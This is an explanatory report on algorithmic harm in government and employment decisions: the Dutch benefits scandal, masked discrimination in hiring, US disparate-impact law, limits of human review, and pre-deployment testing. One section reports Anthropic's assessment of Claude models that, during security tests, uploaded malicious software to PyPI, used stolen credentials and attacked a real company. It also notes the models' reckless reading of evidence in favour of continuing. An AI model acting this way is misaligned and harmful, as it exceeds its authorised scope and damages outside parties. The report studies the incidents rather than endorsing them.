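| The same algorithm if a hospital kept using it despite knowing of the bias | Structural, if commercial pressure explains it | No clear place | Intentional |
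| Many employers rejecting the same people through one shared model | Structural | Systemic risk | Depends on whether they expected it |

All three handle the propaganda campaigns easily. They have more trouble with the usual form of harm from predictive optimisation, in which a system hurts people while doing exactly what its designers specified. A regulator who looked only for malice and malfunction would miss this kind of harm.

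### Harm that continues after warnings

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is harder to classify because officials kept harming parents after others had warned them. The algorithm that Wang and colleagues blame for the false accusations of fraud was only part of the cause.

The tax authority, which paid the benefit, used a risk model to choose which applications an official would check. Not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's risk score, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Investigations could also start without the model. In a 2014 case, a fraud team stopped payments to about 300 families because they used a childminding agency it suspected.

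The rules then turned small errors into large debts. If a parent couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Officials also judged many parents to have acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan.

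An honest parent's average loss is the product of three things:

chance of a check × chance that the official finds a fault × sum reclaimed

The model affects only the first. Suppose that a parent receives €10,000 a year, that 30% of checks find a gap in the paperwork worth €500, and that the authority checks 2% of Dutch parents and 4% of others. With these invented figures, the average losses are:

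| | Dutch parent | Non-Dutch parent |
|---|---|---|
| Biased model, whole benefit reclaimed | €60 | €120 |
| Unbiased model (2% for everyone), whole benefit reclaimed | €60 | €60 |
| Biased model, only the €500 reclaimed | €3 | €6 |

The authority needed to correct the model and change the rule. Correcting only the model would have ended the unequal treatment but left parents with ruinous debts. Changing only the rule would have removed 95% of the loss, but non-Dutch parents would still have lost twice as much as Dutch ones.

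In March 2017 an in-house lawyer advised that the authority had treated families in the 2014 case wrongly and should compensate them. That August the national ombudsman publicly criticised the authority. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. It blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned the next month.

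The biased model and the harsh rule would have caused much of this harm even if everyone had meant well. But officials who had read the warnings could no longer call the harm unexpected. If they carried on because they thought the law left them no choice, they may have been reckless, but this was not misuse, because the hardship was a known side effect. It would be misuse if anyone reclaimed full sums to frighten other parents, because the hardship would then be intended.

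The structural perspective also helps explain this case. Politicians had demanded a tougher approach after a 2013 scandal over Bulgarian gangs claiming Dutch benefits, and one kinder official could not have changed the rule or how the court interpreted it.

### A neutral target that hides discrimination

Someone who wants to discriminate can do so by choosing a suitable target, meaning the outcome a model is trained to predict. The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst call this masking. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for 100 sales jobs, and the employer could train its model on either of two targets. The model is not given an applicant's sex.

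| Target | Men hired | Women hired | Women's hiring rate ÷ men's | Average first-year sales per hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year sales | 52 | 48 | 0.92 | £210,000 |
| Hours worked after 6 pm | 70 | 30 | 0.43 | £180,000 |

A manager who doesn't want to employ mothers could choose evening hours as a model's target to screen them out. Another manager might choose the same target because they sincerely believe evening work shows commitment. The two models would be identical, so no test of the code or its accuracy could show which manager had built which model.

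This case shows a weakness in the good-intentions test. The harm would remain if the sincere manager replaced the prejudiced one, but would largely disappear if the replacement had compared the targets first. An investigator therefore has to ask what a well-meaning person would have done with the same information.

Evidence of intent has to come from outside the model, for example from emails or a list of the targets the employer considered. If the prejudiced manager saw both rows of the table and still chose the second, it is hard to find an innocent explanation, because that choice costs £30,000 in sales per hire. But if the employer kept no record of the first target, an outsider would see only the second row. Keeping such records would also protect an honest employer from a false accusation.

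### A system that causes harm while doing its task

A more autonomous AI system may take a harmful step that no person chose. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had asked the models to find a hidden piece of text on a target machine and told them they had no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

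In the most serious incident, a model named Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of code, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.

Every person involved seems to have meant well, so the harm was unintended by the good-intentions test. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It found no sign that the models pursued goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide their actions.

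Testing what would have changed a model's behaviour is more useful than asking what it intended. Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 mostly continued even with stronger evidence that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented Opus 4.7's attack but not Mythos 5's. Isolating the tests from the internet, as Anthropic had intended, would probably have prevented both.

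An institution that lets such a system act on its own decisions, for example by contacting applicants or changing their records, faces a similar risk. It can't assume that the system will take only harmless steps towards a harmless goal, and it remains responsible for the access it grants.

### How US law treats intent

US discrimination law has separate rules for deliberate and unintended harm. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Knowing that a policy will have a harmful effect isn't enough to prove intent. In a 1979 case about a hiring preference for military veterans, nearly all of them men, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids such a policy only if officials adopted it at least partly because it would disadvantage women.

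Disparate impact does not require intent. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, explains that an employer can be liable if a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the idea to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. Duke Power had required a high-school diploma and test scores, which excluded Black workers at a higher rate and had no proven connection to the jobs. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main employment discrimination law, in 1991.

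A disparity alone doesn't decide a Title VII case, which has up to three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have served its needs with less disparity.

Both managers who chose evening hours could lose such a case. Women's hiring rate was 43% of men's, well below the 80% that federal guidelines have long used as a warning sign, and a better target was available. Only the prejudiced manager would be liable for disparate treatment, and only if someone could prove the motive.

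### Where US enforcement stands

Federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate impact since President Trump ordered them in April 2025 to eliminate its use "to the maximum degree possible", but the statutes have not changed.

The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding, effective 10 December. Those rules implement Title VI, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. The Department of Transportation made the same change in 2026. The Supreme Court had already ruled in 2001 that individuals can't sue under the disparate-impact rules. A police force that uses a racially skewed risk score in good faith therefore no longer risks action under the Justice Department's rules.

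In employment, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the government on law, concluded on 9 June that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that workers can still bring private and state-law claims. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC has since asked the White House to review its proposal to withdraw its hiring guidelines.

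Regulators have made similar changes in consumer protection and lending. In August the Federal Trade Commission said it would no longer pursue disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has narrowed or removed three protections in its fair-lending rules, and civil rights and community groups are challenging the changes in court. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced one of the suits on 29 October, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes that suit as the second.

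Some states are moving in the opposite direction. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, reports that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare. An institution's legal risk from an unintended disparity now depends heavily on where it operates and who can sue.

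### The arguments over disparate impact

The Justice Department argues that the text of Title VI, as the Supreme Court has read it, bans only intentional discrimination. It also argues that liability for unintended disparities pushes institutions to monitor race and adjust their decisions until the numbers balance, and that this is itself unequal treatment. On this view, statistics can still help to uncover intent. The June opinion, as quoted in Manatt's *DOJ*, contrasts the EEOC's approach with using disparities to "smoke out intentional discrimination".

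Supporters of disparate impact reply that people rarely admit to prejudice and that an unjustified barrier hurts those it excludes, whatever its author intended. They can also point out that the text-based argument doesn't apply to Title VII, because Congress wrote the doctrine into that statute. The June opinion therefore has to rest on the Constitution, and the courts may not accept it. The government's own advice has also been inconsistent. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the attorney general recommended in July 2025 that funding recipients evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria.

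The case for a rule based on effects seems stronger than usual for optimised algorithms. Training involves no motive, and the designers of the hospital's cost algorithm gave no sign of one, so a law that requires intent would rarely cover this kind of harm. An institution that faces no penalty also has less reason to look for such harm, which weakens the objection that institutions should prevent it through testing and good management rather than fear of lawsuits.

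The worry about racial balancing has some force against Amsterdam's correction, which weighted records by nationality. It has less force when an institution picks a better target for everyone, as the researchers did when they replaced medical costs with chronic conditions. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in a 2009 case about firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. The city had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored well. The court ruled that this was illegal without strong evidence that keeping the results would have made the city liable for disparate impact. But it also said that before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance.

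## Do human reviewers catch an algorithm's mistakes?

Institutions often defend an algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, as DWP does with its advances model. Many laws require a person to have the final say. Human review protects people only if reviewers can tell the algorithm's mistakes from its correct results, and most of the evidence suggests that they find this hard.

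### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an official in the invented benefits office reads each of the 200 flagged applications and can cancel the inspection. The model correctly flagged 120 of them and wrongly flagged 80. If the official cancels 40 inspections at random, about 16 of those would have been needless and about 24 would have found a wrong award. The office would make about eight more mistakes than with no review.

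When the advice is yes or no, review reduces the number of mistakes only if more than half of the overrides are right. If missing a wrong application is L times as bad as a needless inspection, the share of cancellations that are right must exceed L ÷ (1 + L) for review to help. The office's threshold of 0.4 implies that L is 1.5, so more than 60% of the cancellations would have to be right.

To review a model's decisions well, an official needs information that the model lacks, such as a letter explaining an odd payment. The official also needs time. Reviewing 200 files a month takes about 17 hours at five minutes each, or 100 hours at half an hour each. Officials also need the authority to override the model. If they have to justify every override to a manager, but never an agreement, they will probably stop overriding.

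Feedback may be the hardest to provide, because nobody checks the applications that the official clears. Even a very good official can't catch the 80 wrong applications that scored below the threshold, because they were never sent to the official.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check its results less carefully than one should. It can lead people to follow bad advice despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alert. People can also make the opposite error of ignoring good advice, and the same person can make both errors.

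Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared the policies' assumptions with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies ask. For example, London police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

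Human review is difficult partly because institutions often adopt an algorithm for predicting better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its errors. Green argues that finding the errors is harder than making the prediction in the first place.

The review did not test any of the 41 policies, and some of its evidence favours oversight. In one study it cites, staff using the Allegheny child-welfare tool overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The review therefore gives good reason to doubt a policy that merely assumes oversight works, but it does not prove that oversight always fails.

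### Doctors who could have corrected a biased score

The hospital that ranked patients by predicted cost gave its doctors more information than many reviewers get. It supplied details from medical records and insurance claims for each patient it asked them to consider. A doctor who noticed that a Black patient was sicker than the score implied could have acted on it.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who actually enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, with the groups that other rules would have selected:

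| How patients are chosen | Black share of those enrolled |
|---|---|
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% |
| At random within each score band, at the real enrolment rates | 18.3% |
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions within each score band | 26.9% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions overall | 29.2% |

Choosing the sickest patients in each band would have raised the Black share by 8.6 percentage points over a random choice. Actual enrolment raised it by only 0.9 points. That increase may be due to chance, since it is far from statistically significant (P = 0.83). The evidence that doctors fell far short of fully correcting the algorithm's mistakes is much stronger than the evidence that they partly corrected them.

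The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient used, and doctors may have looked for people likely to benefit rather than those with the most illnesses. The 26.9% is still encouraging in one respect, because that simulation kept the biased score bands and changed only who was chosen within them. A list of each patient's predicted conditions might have helped doctors more than a general request to use their judgement.

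### A randomised trial with judges

In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the bail tool described earlier. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 cases. The tool recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets a defendant go without paying a deposit. The researchers computed the recommendation in every case, even when the judge didn't see it.

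| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Judges paid some attention to the tool's advice, but they set cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without it. The tool therefore mostly changed which defendants had to pay rather than how many did.

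To find out whether these changes were improvements, the researchers had to deal with selective labels, since nobody can observe how a defendant who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment offers a way around this, because both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well. Each such person either gets a signature bond or needlessly faces cash bail. Therefore:

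change in needless cash bail = −(change in signature bonds for people who then behave well)

Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the tool, judges give signature bonds to 600 people who behave well and 150 who don't. With the tool, they give them to 610 who behave well and 140 who don't. Ten fewer signature bonds turn out badly, and judges must also have imposed needless cash bail on ten fewer people, so they make 20 fewer mistakes in total.

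In the real trial, seeing the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) did not significantly change the judges' error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes, and the estimates were fairly precise. Following the tool automatically would have led to more needless cash bail than leaving the decision to the judges.

The apparent conflict with Kleinberg and colleagues, whose simulated algorithm outperformed New York judges, may come from a difference in what was tested. They tested how well an algorithm could choose whom to detain, while the Dane County recommendation comes from a fixed formula that also reflects how much risk the county will accept. A strict formula could make even a good ranking of defendants look poor.

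The result also depends on how much weight each kind of mistake is given. For missed court dates, judges did significantly better than the tool alone if one needless cash bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as one missed appearance. For violent crime, they did significantly better if one needless cash bail counted at least 0.35 times as much as one violent crime. At lower weights, Ben-Michael and colleagues could not tell which was better, and the tool was not clearly better at any weight they tried.

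### Why judges follow advice, and when they override it

Judges may follow a recommendation because it protects them, even if it gives them no new information. Albright (2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*) tested this in Kentucky, where judges could already see whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a law added a recommendation against money bail for the low- and moderate-risk groups. Before the law, 90% of cases fell into those groups, but judges waived money bail in only 32% of them (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*).

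On the state's risk scale, defendants with 13 points got the lenient recommendation but those with 14 did not. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to waive money bail just below that cutoff than just above it. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, partly because the risk label changed from "moderate" to "high" at the same cutoff. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation itself, an increase of about 40% over the 16% of defendants with 14 points who avoided money bail. Some judges had probably ignored the risk labels until the law made them look, and after allowing for this Albright puts the increase at 30% to 40%.

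Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows official advice can share the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. If so, a judge's agreement with an algorithm is weak evidence that the algorithm is right.

The recommendation also helped white defendants more than Black defendants. In a 2024 version of the paper, Albright found that it raised the share who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. If judges had always followed it, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because more of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Most of the difference in the recommendation's effect arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the advice in general. Telling individual judges to treat people with the same score alike would therefore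 have done little to reduce that difference.

An algorithm's advice can also lose influence over time. The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the Kentucky law's initial effect had disappeared by the start of 2016. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little effect on incarceration, although some judges followed them much more closely than others.

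Overriding an algorithm improves decisions only if the judge knows when to do it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, reports that judges rejected 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. The judges had extra information, including details of the charges and of defendants' mental health, but most did not use it well. A court that tracked the results of overrides might learn something from the 10% of judges who did not do worse than the algorithm.

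The studies disagree about whether judges or algorithms decide better, which is unsurprising because they cover different courts and tools and measure success differently. They agree more about how receiving a score affects a judge's decisions. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

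### Caseworkers who never opened the predictions

The Swiss employment service had the opposite problem to automation bias, and Liu and colleagues cite its 2005 pilot as an example of ignored advice. The service tested a system that predicted how many months of stable work a jobseeker would get in the next year after each available type of programme, or after none. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes the trial, in which 146 randomly chosen caseworkers had access to the predictions and 137 others did not.

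The caseworkers with access to the predictions never opened them for 63% of their jobseekers. The researchers also calculated predictions for a second group of jobseekers, whose caseworkers couldn't see them. In both groups, only 12% of jobseekers got the option that the system ranked highest, and 29% got one from its list of statistically best options, so access made no difference to the choices.

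According to J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, the researchers think caseworkers either trusted their own judgement more than the system or feared that it would later restrict their freedom. The caseworkers may also have had different goals. Swiss law emphasises getting people back to work quickly, but in a survey only about 25% of caseworkers chose this as their main goal for low-skilled clients, while 40% chose improving the client's personal situation.

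Behncke and colleagues also note that caseworkers often don't see what happens to people who leave the employment office, so they can't easily learn which programmes work. Earlier Swiss studies had found that caseworkers chose programmes about as well as a random draw would. But the trial can't show whether the system's advice was better, because so few caseworkers followed it.

Making the advice compulsory would solve one problem, but it would stop caseworkers from acting on information the database lacks, such as a client's motivation. The employment service could instead let them depart from the advice if they gave a written reason. Green lists this as an idea that researchers still need to evaluate.

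### Do explanations help?

The experiments in Green's review mostly found that explanations didn't help reviewers see where an algorithm went wrong. Explanations often made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. In one study, this happened even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Training reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it.

Asking people to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's advice has worked better in some experiments. In the benefits office, the official would write down "inspect" or "clear" before the score appeared. This takes longer, because the official has to read the whole file every time. The office can also use these written decisions to see how often the score changed the official's mind. If it inspects a random sample of those cases, it can see whether the changes were for the better.

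Reviewers may find a language model's explanations especially persuasive because they are fluent and specific to the case. The explanations can also omit factors that affected the decision, as in the hiring tests, where the models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender although both affected the decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues asked Llama 3, an open model, to choose between a signature bond and cash bail in the Dane County cases and to explain each choice. Like the PSA, Llama 3 would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did. It is much less capable than the models of late 2026, and it received only the PSA's inputs. No judge read the explanations, so the test didn't measure whether they would have improved or worsened a human decision.

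### A real check, or someone to blame?

Supporters of human review can point to the Allegheny staff who caught errors, and to the Dane County judges, who decided better than the tool would have alone. Review also has purposes other than accuracy. Someone whose payment has stopped may want an official to listen to their circumstances, even if officials are no better than the model at predicting fraud.

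Green thinks that requiring human review often does harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm seem safe and shifts the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation and disciplined the officers involved. The officers should have checked the match, but they had not chosen the system, which the chief himself said was wrong 96% of the time.

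Blame can also shift from officials to the algorithm, as it seems to have done in Kentucky, where the recommendation partly shielded judges. If an agency says its officials decide and the officials say they followed the algorithm, the person harmed may find that nobody accepts responsibility.

The evidence best supports the view that institutions should count human review as a safeguard only after measuring its effect. Ugale (2026) argues similarly in *Bias in the Loop* that over-reliance on fraud risk scores is a predictable human tendency that agencies should look for in pilots and audits. Green would go further, requiring agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works and then win public approval before using the algorithm.

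The Dane County trial needed only to vary at random whether a judge saw a score, and a judge still decided every case. This weakens the objection critics could raise that few agencies can afford a trial of every tool. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer randomised trial of the PSA in Utah to compare judges alone, judges with the tool and the tool alone. The researchers also had all the information available to the judges, which makes it easier to separate the effect of a decision from the reasons for it.

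A trial may also show that an institution has been trying to fix the wrong part of the process. Green argues that an agency should improve an algorithm or stop using it if officials would have to override it often to make it safe. In the interim results from Dane County, judges did about as well without the algorithm's score as with it, so on those results the county could have stopped using it.

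## What should be tested before an algorithm is allowed to decide?

An institution should first ask whether it needs an algorithm. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) argues that too many US state leaders skip this question and go straight to how to introduce AI. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) raise a related concern in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*: developers who work through a checklist on the way to a release are treating deployment as the default and may brush problems aside. Each check in this table therefore has a result that should stop the project.

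| Check | Question | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Need | Would a prediction tell us what to do? | Nobody can say what action would help the people picked out |
| 2. Target | Does the recorded outcome stand for what we care about? | It is further off for some groups, and no better target exists |
| 3. Simple rule | Does the model beat a rule that staff could apply by hand? | The gain is too small to justify the cost |
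| 4. Local accuracy | Does it work on our own records? | Errors exceed limits set in advance |
| 5. Silent run | Does it work on new cases while nobody acts on the scores? | Errors exceed the limits, or staff could not handle the alerts |
| 6. Live pilot | What happens when staff act on a few hundred scores? | Needless interventions, or gaps between groups, exceed the limits |
| 7. Randomised comparison | Are people better off than under the existing process? | They are worse off, or the gain is too small to matter |
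| 8. Attack test | Can someone cheaply obtain a wrong decision? | A cheap trick works and the institution can't block it |
| 9. Appeal and switch-off | Can people get mistakes corrected in time, and can staff work without the model? | Either answer is no |

The cheapest checks, and those that affect nobody, come first. The last two checks are an exception because a pilot affects real people. The institution should try some basic attacks and open an appeal route before the pilot begins, then repeat both checks at full scale.

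### Is a prediction the right tool?

Some decisions need only a forecast. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella wants to know whether it will rain, and carrying one doesn't change the weather. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and others argue that many policy problems are like this. Their main example is hip and knee replacement, which does little for a patient who dies within the year.

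Wang and colleagues doubt that the example works. By Kleinberg's own figures, taking operations away from the riskiest 10% of patients would avoid 10,512 futile ones, but would also postpone 38,533 for patients who would have survived the year. The freed operations would go to other people, so the exchange might still be worthwhile. But a forecast of deaths can't show whether it is, because it doesn't measure how much each patient would gain from surgery.

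An institution that focuses on prediction can also overlook a cheaper remedy. Courts use models to predict who will miss a hearing, but Wang and colleagues cite research in which reminding defendants of the date reduced missed hearings. A court that has never tried reminders should try them before it buys a model.

### What would you ask an oracle?

Coston and colleagues propose questions for examining the task and the target before anyone trains a model. They centre on validity, which means that a model really predicts what its designers think it predicts. The institution would write down its answers in five parts:

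1. **The decision:** what it is for, and which decisions come before and after it.
2. **Construct validity:** whether the target stands for what the institution cares about.
3. **Internal validity:** whether there is a defensible reason to connect each input with the outcome.
4. **External validity:** whether the people in the records resemble the people the model will score.
5. **Trade-offs:** what benefit the institution expects, and whether it outweighs the problems found so far.

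For the second part, they suggest imagining an oracle that can answer any question about the future. A child welfare office might ask it whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The office's records contain only substitutes for the answer. One is whether somebody reports the family again, which can happen without any harm and is more likely for poor families even when the true risk is the same. Another is whether the child is later removed from home, which the office learns only for families it investigates.

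Coston and colleagues offer these questions as a sketch that still needs feedback from practitioners, and say that good answers alone can't justify a model. An institution that wants to use a model also has a reason to answer too favourably. Coston's team suggests that it could publish its answers or submit them to an independent board, as medical researchers submit their plans to an ethics committee.

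### Testing for something the score must not track

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns part of this review into a statistical test. Discriminant validity means that a measure does not capture something it should not. A law school, for example, wants a score that tracks academic success, not race or gender. The test has four steps:

1. The analyst chooses one or more outcomes that the score may track, such as first-year grades, and one that it must not, such as race.
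2. For each outcome separately, the analyst converts the scores into probabilities that fit that outcome as well as possible.
3. The analyst calculates a penalty for each person and each outcome, for instance the negative logarithm used in training.
4. The score passes if the penalties are reliably larger for the forbidden outcome.

With a single permitted outcome, the score should satisfy:

average penalty for race > average penalty for grades

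A score that tracks the forbidden outcome at least as well as the permitted ones has at most about a 5% chance of passing the test. A sound score may also fail, for instance because the sample is too small, so Coston treats a failure as inconclusive.

Coston tried the test on a model that used law students' admission test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The model passed for gender and failed for race. A version trained to hide race also failed.

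The failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93% of the students in the data were white. With a score that held no information, the forecast for every student would be a 93% chance of being white, with an average penalty of 0.25, and a 50% chance of above-median grades, with an average penalty of 0.69. A good score that was right about grades 80% of the time but held no information about race would also fail, with average penalties of 0.50 for grades and 0.25 for race.

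The AUC doesn't depend on how common each group is, so it avoids this problem. The model's AUC was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for the grades it was trained to predict. For gender it was 0.50, the same as guessing. Coston's worry about race therefore seems justified, but an institution should look at the AUC as well as the test, especially when one group is much larger than the other.

COMPAS scores also did not track re-arrest significantly better than they tracked being under 25 or being Black, although the result for race narrowly missed the cut-off (P = 0.0255, against a limit of 0.025). Even a pass would not have proved much, because re-arrest may be a poor stand-in for crime. To check that, an institution needs a second measure of what the score is meant to predict, as the researchers had when they compared patients' costs with their chronic conditions. If a score keeps failing on a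 large sample, Coston recommends that developers reconsider the target and the task before they adjust the model.

### Would a simple rule do as well?

Many models do little better than a very simple rule. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a model with two facts about each defendant was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which had access to 137. According to Coston, most of the predictive power in such models comes from age and prior offences. FICO, the US credit-scoring company, found that complex models did only slightly better than simpler ones, and chose the simpler ones because they were easier to explain.

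The invented benefits office can make this comparison with the month in which it inspected all 1,000 applications. Suppose it looks back at four ways of choosing 200 of them:

| Method | Wrong applications found | Needless inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 40 | 160 |
| Caseworkers' judgement | 90 | 110 |
| Rule based on payroll mismatches and recent moves | 112 | 88 |
| Model | 120 | 80 |

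The model finds 30 more wrong applications than the caseworkers do, and the rule finds 22 more than the caseworkers, so the model finds only eight more than the rule. The office has to decide whether those eight justify the cost of maintaining the model and the difficulty of explaining its decisions. If the office had compared the model only with its caseworkers, it would have credited machine learning with a gain that came mostly from checking payroll records.

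### Why a vendor's figures are not enough

Liu and colleagues warn that a vendor's performance figures may not apply to the institution that buys its model. In the best-known example, Epic advertised an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on data from three sites, but an outside test published in 2021 found an AUC of only 0.63 among patients at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis there and raised alerts on 18% of all patients.

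About 6.6% of the patients in that test had sepsis, which gives these results for every 1,000 patients:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 776 | 934 |
| All | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Only 12% of the alerts were right. If the hospital had picked 180 names at random, it would have caught about 12 of the 66 patients, so the model was better than chance, but not by enough to rely on.

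Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the same model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined the outside studies they judged suitable and got an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. They could do the same for four other Epic tools. Two of these, which predict readmission and death, also scored below the range Epic had reported, but one that predicts patient deterioration scored 0.79, almost exactly as Epic had said. Vendor figures aren't always inflated, but a hospital can't know which are accurate without checking them.

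Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the original at every site. In August 2025, 95 organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 still used the original.

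The new version also needs local checks. When Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so neither could safely have copied the other's. The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42% of all cases there.

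### A silent run

These four health systems were already acting on the new model's alerts when the researchers measured its accuracy. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study used those orders to decide who had sepsis. An alert could therefore have led to the orders that made it count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no overall change in sepsis rates, which makes a large effect unlikely. A silent run avoids the problem because nobody who treats the patients sees the scores.

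Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe a silent run at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. The hospital group trained the second version of Epic's sepsis model on about 250,000 of its own past visits, then used it to score 198,494 new ones. The computer stored a new score every 15 minutes but did not show it to doctors.

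The model's AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used, so a vendor could truthfully quote the highest figure. The researchers also tested whether the model identified sepsis before doctors suspected it. When they kept only the scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, often a sign that the doctor suspects sepsis, the AUC of 0.89 fell to 0.75. It didn't fall when they used orders for blood cultures or antibiotics as the cut-off, so the evidence is mixed. Some of the model's apparent performance may come from patients whom doctors were already worried about.

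At one threshold, the model would have caught 82% of sepsis cases, and about one alert in nine would have been correct. So before sending any alerts, the hospitals could work out how many extra patients staff would have to assess. The benefits office could run a similar test by storing the scores in a file while caseworkers decide as usual, and by inspecting a random sample of low-scoring applications.

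### From a pilot to a randomised trial

A live pilot can show how staff will react to the scores, which a silent run can't. Amsterdam's pilot revealed problems that earlier tests had missed. But a pilot also exposes real people to mistakes, so it should be small, and the institution should decide beforehand what would end it.

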